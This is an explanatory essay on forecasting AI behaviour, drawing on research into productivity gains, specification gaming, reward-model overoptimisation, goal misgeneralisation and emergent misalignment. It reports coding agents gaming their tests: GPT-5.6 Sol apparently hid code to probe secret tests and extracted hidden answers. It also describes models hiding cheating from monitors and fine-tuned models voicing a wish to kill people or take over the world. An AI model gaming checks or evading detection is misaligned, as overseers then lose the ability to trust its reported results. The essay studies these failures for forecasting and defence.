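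Suppose a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%, but if the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the trial will find a saving of 10%. The developers' confidence in AI led them to withhold jobs like these, which removed much of the evidence that could have confirmed or corrected that confidence. METR therefore thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, and by more than the raw results suggest, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

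Researchers can avoid the refusals by giving every participant AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that further trains a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much time either model saves over working without AI.

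Self-reported gains from AI have meanwhile grown much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive data display that their project hardly needs.

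METR doubts even the lower figures. Its staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect published work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

### Judging a model by one success

To forecast how AI will do on a new job, people have to go by what they have seen it do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalisation function and write it as

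*b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*)

This is the probability that a person gives to model *f* answering question *x* correctly, after seeing its answer to another question, *x′*.

To measure this, the researchers asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 standard test tasks, ranging from arithmetic to law. People didn't revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to pick pairs that were likely to prompt a revision. They collected 18,972 examples in all. BERT predicted fairly well when people would revise their estimates. People did so more readily after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

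Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly tracked one player's position through a puzzle about a football team, then failed the same kind of puzzle about another player. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that it would solve the second puzzle, an inference that would often be sensible if the model were a person.

A more capable model can produce worse results if its successes lead users to trust it with tasks it can't do. In an example from the paper, two models can do all arithmetic, and the better one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user trusts the first model only with arithmetic, but gives the second all three subjects after seeing it do multivariable calculus. With 100 questions in each subject, the first model gets 100 right and none wrong, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong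 answer earns 0, the better model scores 200 and the weaker one 100. If each wrong answer instead loses 10 points, the better model scores −800 and the weaker one still scores 100.

Vafa and colleagues tested eight models from 2023, using BERT's predictions to stand in for people's beliefs. A model scored higher if people were predicted to trust it on questions it got right and doubt it on questions it got wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they would for a user who wants 99% confidence before relying on the model, Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, and GPT-4 lowest, at 0.379.

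That second gap is small and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. Because errors are weighted so heavily, the score is close to one minus people's average confidence in the questions a model got wrong. People would therefore have given either model a chance of roughly 60% on questions it then got wrong. The ranking of these models is out of date, and people may generalise differently as they get to know newer ones. The risk that people will delegate too much because they saw a model succeed does not depend on the ranking.

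Something similar may have misled METR's developers and experts. One developer estimated that AI had saved three hours on a first attempt at an unfamiliar kind of script, but that success is a poor guide to how much AI helps with code the developer has maintained for years. Earlier trials on small, self-contained programming tasks had found time savings of 21% and 56%, and the experts' forecasts for the large projects were about midway between these figures.

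### More code, but how much more software?

Records of output don't depend on anyone's impression of speed, but someone has to choose which output to count. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, and chose to measure it by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds those changes to the product.

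*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026. By then the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure of 21.2. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI, using colleagues in the same months as a control. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Other methods gave smaller effects, so the size of the change is less certain than its direction.

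The gain began at about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew with months of practice, so a short trial would have missed most of it. Adoption raised output by 44% in newer projects, but only by a statistically insignificant 12% in projects from before 2022. This difference fits METR's explanation of its 2025 result.

Pull requests grew larger over the period, so developers had not reached the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review spread to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though it would not reveal slower damage. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because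 this company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

The gains from AI tools shrink between writing code and getting it to users. In a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Adopting all the tools up to autonomous agents raised the number of commits by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and releases (packaged versions that users can install) by only 30%. The number of new apps rose overall across the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

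Their explanation is that code and human effort complement each other, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), the output of a stage is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the code coming in and *H* the human effort of reviewing and finishing it, both starting at 1. Raising *A* to 2.8 raises output by 24%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If human effort doubles as well, output reaches 2.3 times its starting level.

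Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, find the same kind of bottleneck across 718 firms. AI agents led to longer reviews and a larger share of changes needing revision. Demirer and colleagues could not observe software built for companies' internal use and judged quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Still, a manager who correctly forecast a large increase in code could easily have been wrong about how much more software customers would get.

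### Recording forecasts and results

A principal can guard against both mistakes by writing down, before each job, how long they expect it to take with and without the agent, and what result would count as success. Doing a random sample of the jobs without AI then provides a comparison that people can't get from memory. The sample has to come from an existing list, or people will leave out the jobs they dread doing unaided. If nobody will work without AI, the principal can still compare two tools, or introduce a tool to one team at a time.

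The recorded time should include checking and repairing the agent's work, and someone should check later whether the result was used. A precise estimate requires many tasks. METR's first trial used 246 and produced a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide, and halving that width would take nearly 1,000. A small team will probably detect only large effects, though it could pool its records with other teams.

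Forecasters can then use the comparison to correct their next forecast. In the 100-minute example, the developers expected jobs with AI to take 76 minutes, but they took 119, so the developers should have multiplied their estimates by about 1.6. Such a correction soon goes out of date. Months later, some of the same developers appeared to save 18% of their time with AI, and anyone still applying the old factor would have turned down useful help.

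The median respondent to METR's survey expects AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, compared with 2 in March 2026. METR wants to survey the same people again, but a second survey would only show whether they still believe in the gain. Finding out whether they achieved it would require measuring their work.

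## Specification gaming: predicting when a proxy stops tracking the goal

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning. OpenAI wanted it to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The agent's reward was the game's score, which comes only from hitting targets along the route, not from progress around the course. OpenAI had put the game in an internal benchmark on the assumption that a high score would reflect a well-run race.

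The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more on average than human players. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that it raced better than people.

Score and racing skill probably do go together among human players, because most of them are trying to win the race. The agent was not trying to win, so its score did not track its racing skill. Google DeepMind (2020) classes the points as a shaping reward, which rewards steps on the way to a goal, and notes that such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns a value to every position and gives the agent the change in value as it moves. Ignoring any discount for delay, a boat that circles back to its starting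 point then earns nothing overall. OpenAI could have predicted the problem before training by checking whether the boat could earn points by going in a loop, though few real tasks are simple enough to search for loops.

### How far to push a proxy

Many proxies are useful up to a point. Developers of chat models often use a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Optimizing for a higher score improves the answers at first but later makes them worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the point at which the answers start to get worse.

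The researchers needed far more judgements of quality than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

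KL = E[log *π*(*x*) − log *π*₀(*x*)]

Here *π*(*x*) is the probability of answer *x* after optimisation, *π*₀(*x*) is its probability under the original model, and the average is over answers drawn after optimisation. The divergence is zero if optimisation has not changed the probabilities. For best-of-*n* sampling it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, where log is the natural logarithm.

The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. If *R* is the true reward, measured by the gold model and set to zero for the original model, the curves that fitted best were

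best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constant *a* reflects how much true reward improves at first, and *b* how strongly further optimisation counts against it. Each method has its own constants. Suppose that *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 for best-of-*n* sampling:

| Number of samples (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | True reward (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
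| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

True reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) = 2 and falls back to zero at *d* = *a*/*b* = 4, while the proxy's score rises throughout.

A principal who gets the constants slightly wrong loses little near the peak. If *b* is really 0.275, the best number of samples is about 73, but taking 147 still yields 0.90 instead of 0.91. The same error matters much more at 60,000 samples, where the forecast would be 0.66 and the result 0.41. In reinforcement learning, the error matters more even at the peak, which comes at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). With the same illustrative constants, a principal who stopped at the forecast peak would lose about 8% of the attainable reward, compared with 1% for sampling.

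Gao and colleagues also tested their best-of-*n* formula as a forecast. They chose it after seeing data only up to 1,000 samples, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after seeing all the data, so it had no such test.

The curves are averages over many questions, and the scores for a single question can follow a quite different pattern. When the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a higher gold score than the sponge.

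The optimizer's curse explains part of the gap between proxy and true reward, and Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinkage formula that corrects for it. But under that formula, true reward rises more slowly than the proxy and never falls. They attribute the fall that actually occurs mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

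Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered little. True reward peaked at almost the same distance for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

### The missing measurement

To use these curves, a principal has to measure the true goal, at least for a while. For best-of-*n* sampling, *R*/*d* = *a* − *bd* is a straight line, so accurate measurements at two distances would determine both constants. A company could pay a panel of careful judges for those measurements, then use the curve instead of the panel to decide how many samples to take.

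In the experiment, the gold model was right by definition, but human judges can be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. If judges make the same mistakes as the proxy, their scores will keep rising while actual performance falls.

Later work has used other stand-ins for the true goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to study training methods that have no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against one automated judge and evaluated them with a panel of three others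 from different model families. A response that exploits an error in the training judge is less likely to score well with the panel, unless the other judges make the same error.

The curves are also less useful for deciding how many comparisons a principal should buy. More comparisons made the proxy better, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much better, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still lists this as a gap. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs were not.

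### Sudden changes of strategy

Gradual curves let a forecaster predict later behavior from the early part. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases where the early part gave little warning. They trained agents in simulations of road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, and insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these four settings and compared neural networks whose sizes differed by factors of a hundred to ten thousand.

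Larger networks usually scored higher on the proxy, but for five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a particular size.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

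An invented example shows how keeping a car from merging can raise average speed while lengthening the average journey. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 travel at 28 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 20 travel at 30, and the average across all 21 cars is 28.6. Over three kilometres, every journey takes 107 seconds if the car merges. If it is held up and takes ten minutes, the average journey takes 124 seconds.

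A forecaster who had tested only the small networks would have measured the harm from clumsy merging and seen no sign that larger networks would block the ramp. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to keep such systems safe. The proxy and the goal were strongly and positively correlated in most settings, even where true reward fell, so a good correlation gave no protection either. A correlation only covers the kinds of situations the agent has already encountered, and a new strategy leads to different ones.

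Some proxies did not cause this problem. In Riverraid, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting also scored more points, because better pilots passed more checkpoints, although a few exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start. In the diabetes simulation, the harm came gradually. Larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, which counted as a failure because the true goal was low cost.

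Network size mattered a lot here, whereas Gao and colleagues found it made little difference to the language model. But they compared only two sizes, and their larger model seems to have exploited the reward model in much the same way as the smaller one. Results from a small model are a reasonable guide as long as a larger one does more of the same, but they are a poor guide to a strategy that the small model could not find or carry out.

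Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad agents after training. They gave each detector a trusted agent, whose behaviour a person had found acceptable, and measured how differently a new agent acted in the same situations. The table gives the probability that a detector rated a randomly chosen bad agent more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. The first two detectors average the difference over time, using two formulas, and the third uses the range of the difference.

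| Setting and flaw in the proxy | Average (Jensen–Shannon) | Average (Hellinger) | Range (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging: speed measured only near the ramp | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging: speed instead of commute | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19: political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

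Every detector performed close to chance on at least one task, and a principal would not know beforehand which detector would suit a new task. The samples were also small. The first row compares seven bad agents with three acceptable ones, for 21 pairs, so the difference between 81.0% and 76.2% is a single pair. The researchers left out agents that were hard to classify, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

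### When the test score is the proxy

Capable coding agents now game the tests that developers use to evaluate them. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found explicit reward hacking by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model judge detected the clear cases well, and hidden tests did little to improve detection.

In June 2026, gaming spoiled one of the field's main measurements while METR (2026) was estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's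 *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate then depended on how METR scored those attempts:

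| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

A simplified example shows how much a scoring rule can change the result. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. It attempts 20 eight-hour tasks, solves 10 honestly, cheats on 5 and fails 5. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds half the time, so its horizon is eight hours. If the cheating attempts are discarded, it succeeds on 10 of 15, which is odds of two to one, so the horizon is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the odds are three to one and the horizon is 24 hours. METR's figures are much further apart, partly because discarding Sol's cheating attempts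 left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

None of the three rules measures the model's ability alone. Counting cheating as failure mixes ability with aims, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts assumes that the tasks where Sol cheated were no harder for it than others of the same length, which is doubtful if it cheats when it is stuck. Counting cheating as failure is the most relevant rule for a principal who wants to know how often Sol will deliver honest work under similar conditions. METR thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may not carry over to other work.

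METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still had to judge whether Sol was dangerously capable, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This approach is sensible, but gaming could have inflated the other scores too, and an extrapolated trend is a poor guide to abrupt changes like those Pan and colleagues found. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, and says that this did not change its conclusions.

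Gaming harms a forecast more than ordinary noise does because it biases the results in the agent's favor. Suppose a principal should delegate if the chance of failure is below 10%. An agent passes 94 of 100 trial tasks, so the principal forecasts a 6% failure rate and delegates. If the agent gamed 8 of those passes, the true failure rate was 14%. A trial with 1,000 tasks would reduce random error, but the forecast would still be too low if the agent gamed tasks at the same rate.

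The principal could choose 20 of the 94 passes at random and have someone examine the work closely. Even if the examiner would recognise any gamed pass they saw, there is a 14% chance that the sample will include none of the eight gamed passes. Examining 40 passes would reduce this to about 1%.

Misbehaviour may also become harder to detect. METR took some comfort in Sol's misbehaviour being overt enough to notice. It also praised OpenAI for not training the model on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, because such training could teach it to hide its intentions. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less visibly, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A drop in detected cheating could therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it hides cheating better, so a principal should ask what changed in training before forecasting less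 cheating.

### Forecasting reward hacking before training

Developers would prefer to know about reward hacking before paying for a training run, particularly since hacking learned in training can lead to other misbehaviour. One simple method is to count how often the model hacks before training and to expect hacking to become dominant sooner if the count is high. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that hacking depends on the course of training as well as on flaws in the reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) confirms that the simple method is unreliable, because in its experiments hacking sometimes took longer to become dominant in a model that hacked more at the start.

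Deng and colleagues trained small language models on programming problems with a known loophole. In one version, the model could write its own test function, which the scoring program would run. In the other, it could see example tests and write code that returned only their expected answers. The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks, and tried to predict that step.

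Their simulator does not imitate the neural network. For each programming problem it keeps three probabilities, for a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws some attempts at random and then updates the probabilities, in outline by

new probabilities ∝ *α* × old probabilities + *β*

where *α* strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and *β* introduces new ones. Both depend on the attempts just drawn, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The simulator learns these effects from a few real training runs.

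Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight training plans, which differed in, for example, the order of the problems, and ran each plan ten times to check. For comparison, they used five of each plan's ten runs to predict the other five.

| | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
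| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across plans | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss on the early-onset forecast | 0.079 | 0.083 |

Lower is better in the first and last rows. The simulator did well on typical onset and on ranking the plans, though part of its advantage comes from the noise in a median of five runs. The last row scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of runs will have reached onset, which is the figure a cautious developer would care about most. The simulator was only slightly better on this row.

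The forecasts did help Deng and colleagues choose better orderings of the same problems. In real runs, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with their four new orderings than with four standard ones, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before then. Hacking still became dominant eventually, so the developer has to stop training before then.

More attempts per problem also made hacking start earlier in training. If a model has a 0.1% chance of hacking on each attempt, it has a 1.6% chance of finding the hack at least once in 16 attempts and a 6.2% chance in 64. Once the hack succeeds, training reinforces it.

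The simulator can forecast only loopholes that the developer already knows about and can detect, and only on problems that appeared in the earlier runs. Results from one set of tasks may not carry over to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to hack was harder than expected. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the instructions asked them to look for hacks. Deng and colleagues also used Qwen models, but hacking came to dominate many of their runs.

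Developers can also update the forecast during training. EleutherAI estimated the probability of exploits that were still too rare to count directly. The early estimates were inaccurate, but they helped predict when a model was on course to learn an exploit. Watching only the visible hacks is riskier. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes training runs in which models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then went back to solving the problems properly, and later rewrote the tests successfully. A developer who checked during the middle phase would have seen hacking decline and might have let the run continue.

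## Goal misgeneralisation: predicting behaviour in conditions not seen in training

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward had no loophole like the one in the boat race. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all of which had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

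The agent learned to finish these levels reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. It still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

The success rate alone can hide this failure, because a coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The replication suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

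Langosco and colleagues also found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in the test, and that moving it more often helped further.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent that misses the coin may have the wrong goal or may just play badly. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path *τ* that the agent took. One is that it was pursuing some reward *R*. The other is that it was a "device", a fixed rule *d* that turns each observation into an action without aiming at anything. The probability of the path under each explanation is

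*p*_agent(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*), summed over possible rewards

*p*_device(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*), summed over possible devices

where *η* is the prior probability of each reward or device. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new conditions and *p*_agent is greater than *p*_device on average.

The researchers checked this on a small grid. A simulated walker that always headed for the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, while one that mostly wandered at random had a 6.7% probability. The calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments, so for CoinRun they had to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour.

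*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for any learning system. It occurs when the system's behaviour in new conditions fits some other goal and not the intended one, although the system is capable of achieving the intended goal there. Under this definition, a system is capable of a task if a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well.

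In their language-model example, they gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Every expression in the samples had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known. The samples were consistent with both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question before answering".

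An agent can also create the new conditions itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In runs of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps didn't do this. A principal who lets an agent work for much longer than it did in training therefore takes a risk, even if nothing else about the job changes.

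### Why no training score could have predicted this

Take two hypotheses about the CoinRun agent, that it goes to the coin and that it goes right. Bayes' rule says how a forecaster should update the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × P(what the agent did | goes to the coin) / P(what the agent did | goes right)

When the coin is at the right-hand end, both hypotheses predict the same run, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, whether after one level or 100,000. A high training score only rules out agents that can't finish the levels.

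If 2% of 1,000 levels have the coin away from the right-hand end, only about 20 levels help to distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that runs right, but 20 can be enough. If a coin-seeking agent always gets the coin and a right-running agent gets it by accident 59% of the time, then seeing an agent get it in all 20 levels multiplies the odds that it seeks the coin by (1/0.59)²⁰, or about 38,000. A forecaster who began at 9 to 1 in favour of "goes right" would end at more than 4,000 to 1 in favour of "goes to the coin".

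Without those levels, the forecast depends entirely on the prior for which goals this kind of network tends to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour goals that rely on simpler features or offer more frequent reward. That is a reason to suspect that the network learned to "go right", but it doesn't give a probability. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of goal misgeneralisation shows only that both outcomes are possible, not which will occur.

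The Bayesian picture describes neural networks only loosely, because training adjusts the network's connections towards whatever earned reward rather than keeping a list of hypotheses and weighing them. The result can be a mixture of them. The agent with the shields ended up between the two extremes, collecting some apples but fewer than it should have.

Different parts of one agent can follow different goals. The CoinRun agent consisted of an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor carried on through it all 114 times it got there, behaviour that neither "goes to the coin" nor "stops at the wall" describes.

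A maze experiment also departs from the Bayesian account. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then scattered the cheese over a region around the corner during training. Many levels now contradicted "go to the corner", yet the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A forecaster could fit this result to the Bayesian account by adding a hypothesis such as "go to the corner and look around", but would have to think of that hypothesis before making the forecast.

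Shah and colleagues suggest training several models and asking a person to decide whenever the models disagree. This would probably have failed in CoinRun, where agents trained from different random starting points learned the same behaviour. They would all have run past the coin, so no person would have been asked to decide.

Testing the agent on ten levels with the coin moved would have been enough to expose it, because an agent that runs right has only a 0.5% chance of picking up all ten coins. But as with the developer's locked test files, someone first has to think of which condition to change.

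### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a language model, training it further on a small set of examples for a particular job. They need to forecast what else the training will change. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the model then answered questions unrelated to code by expressing a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world.

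Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It poses the same forecasting problem as goal misgeneralisation, though it is not strictly a case of it, because the training examples were themselves bad. Misaligned answers made up 20% of answers to eight questions that the researchers had picked because the results were interesting, and 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how often the behaviour occurs.

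The code alone was not enough to predict the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about what kind of author would write them. Supplying flawed code without a warning suggests that the author may be malicious, but a security course is a harmless reason to supply it.

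The discovery was partly an accident. *finding emergent misalignment*, a first-hand account, says the experiment came from earlier failed attempts to test whether a model trained to write insecure code could report that it was doing so.

AI safety experts also seem to have been surprised that narrow harmful training produced broader misalignment. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), an anonymous blog post, reports that they failed to predict this in a pre-registered survey. This is weak evidence, and the size of their error depends on the probabilities they gave. An expert who gave the result a 40% chance made a much smaller error than one who gave it 2%.

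Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, to rule out changes that any fine-tuning might cause. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both of their training runs. A developer who first tried the training on a small model would probably have concluded that it was safe.

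According to Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers at Imperial College London found higher rates of misalignment in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports than in models trained on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on these three subjects gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts on other subjects.

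Reward hacking can have the same effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model on reward hacking made it broadly misaligned even though the examples contained nothing harmful. The effect was stronger in larger models and weak or absent in two smaller ones. A developer who finds that a model has learned to game its tests should therefore check its behaviour in other situations.

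### Stopping the spread

In the insecure-code experiment, models learned most of the task before they became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last copy with no significant misalignment. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the task. In a typical case, a developer could therefore stop training early and lose little of the task performance.

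The right time to stop training varied. Out of 40 training steps, the last safe copy of the model came at step 8 in both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, but at steps 24 and 12 in the two runs of Qwen3-235B. A developer therefore can't reuse a stopping point from another model, or even from another run of the same model, and has to test for misalignment during training.

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to link the behaviour to the instruction. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which this reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. Targeted prompts could still bring back much of the misalignment, so a low rate on ordinary prompts would be a poor forecast of the model's behaviour on unusual ones.

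### Predicting one rate from another

A developer can sometimes forecast misbehaviour on one subject from misbehaviour on another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often they gave unsafe advice on other subjects. If *p* is the rate on the training subject and *q* the rate on another subject, the results roughly followed

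Φ⁻¹(*q*) = *α* + *β*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

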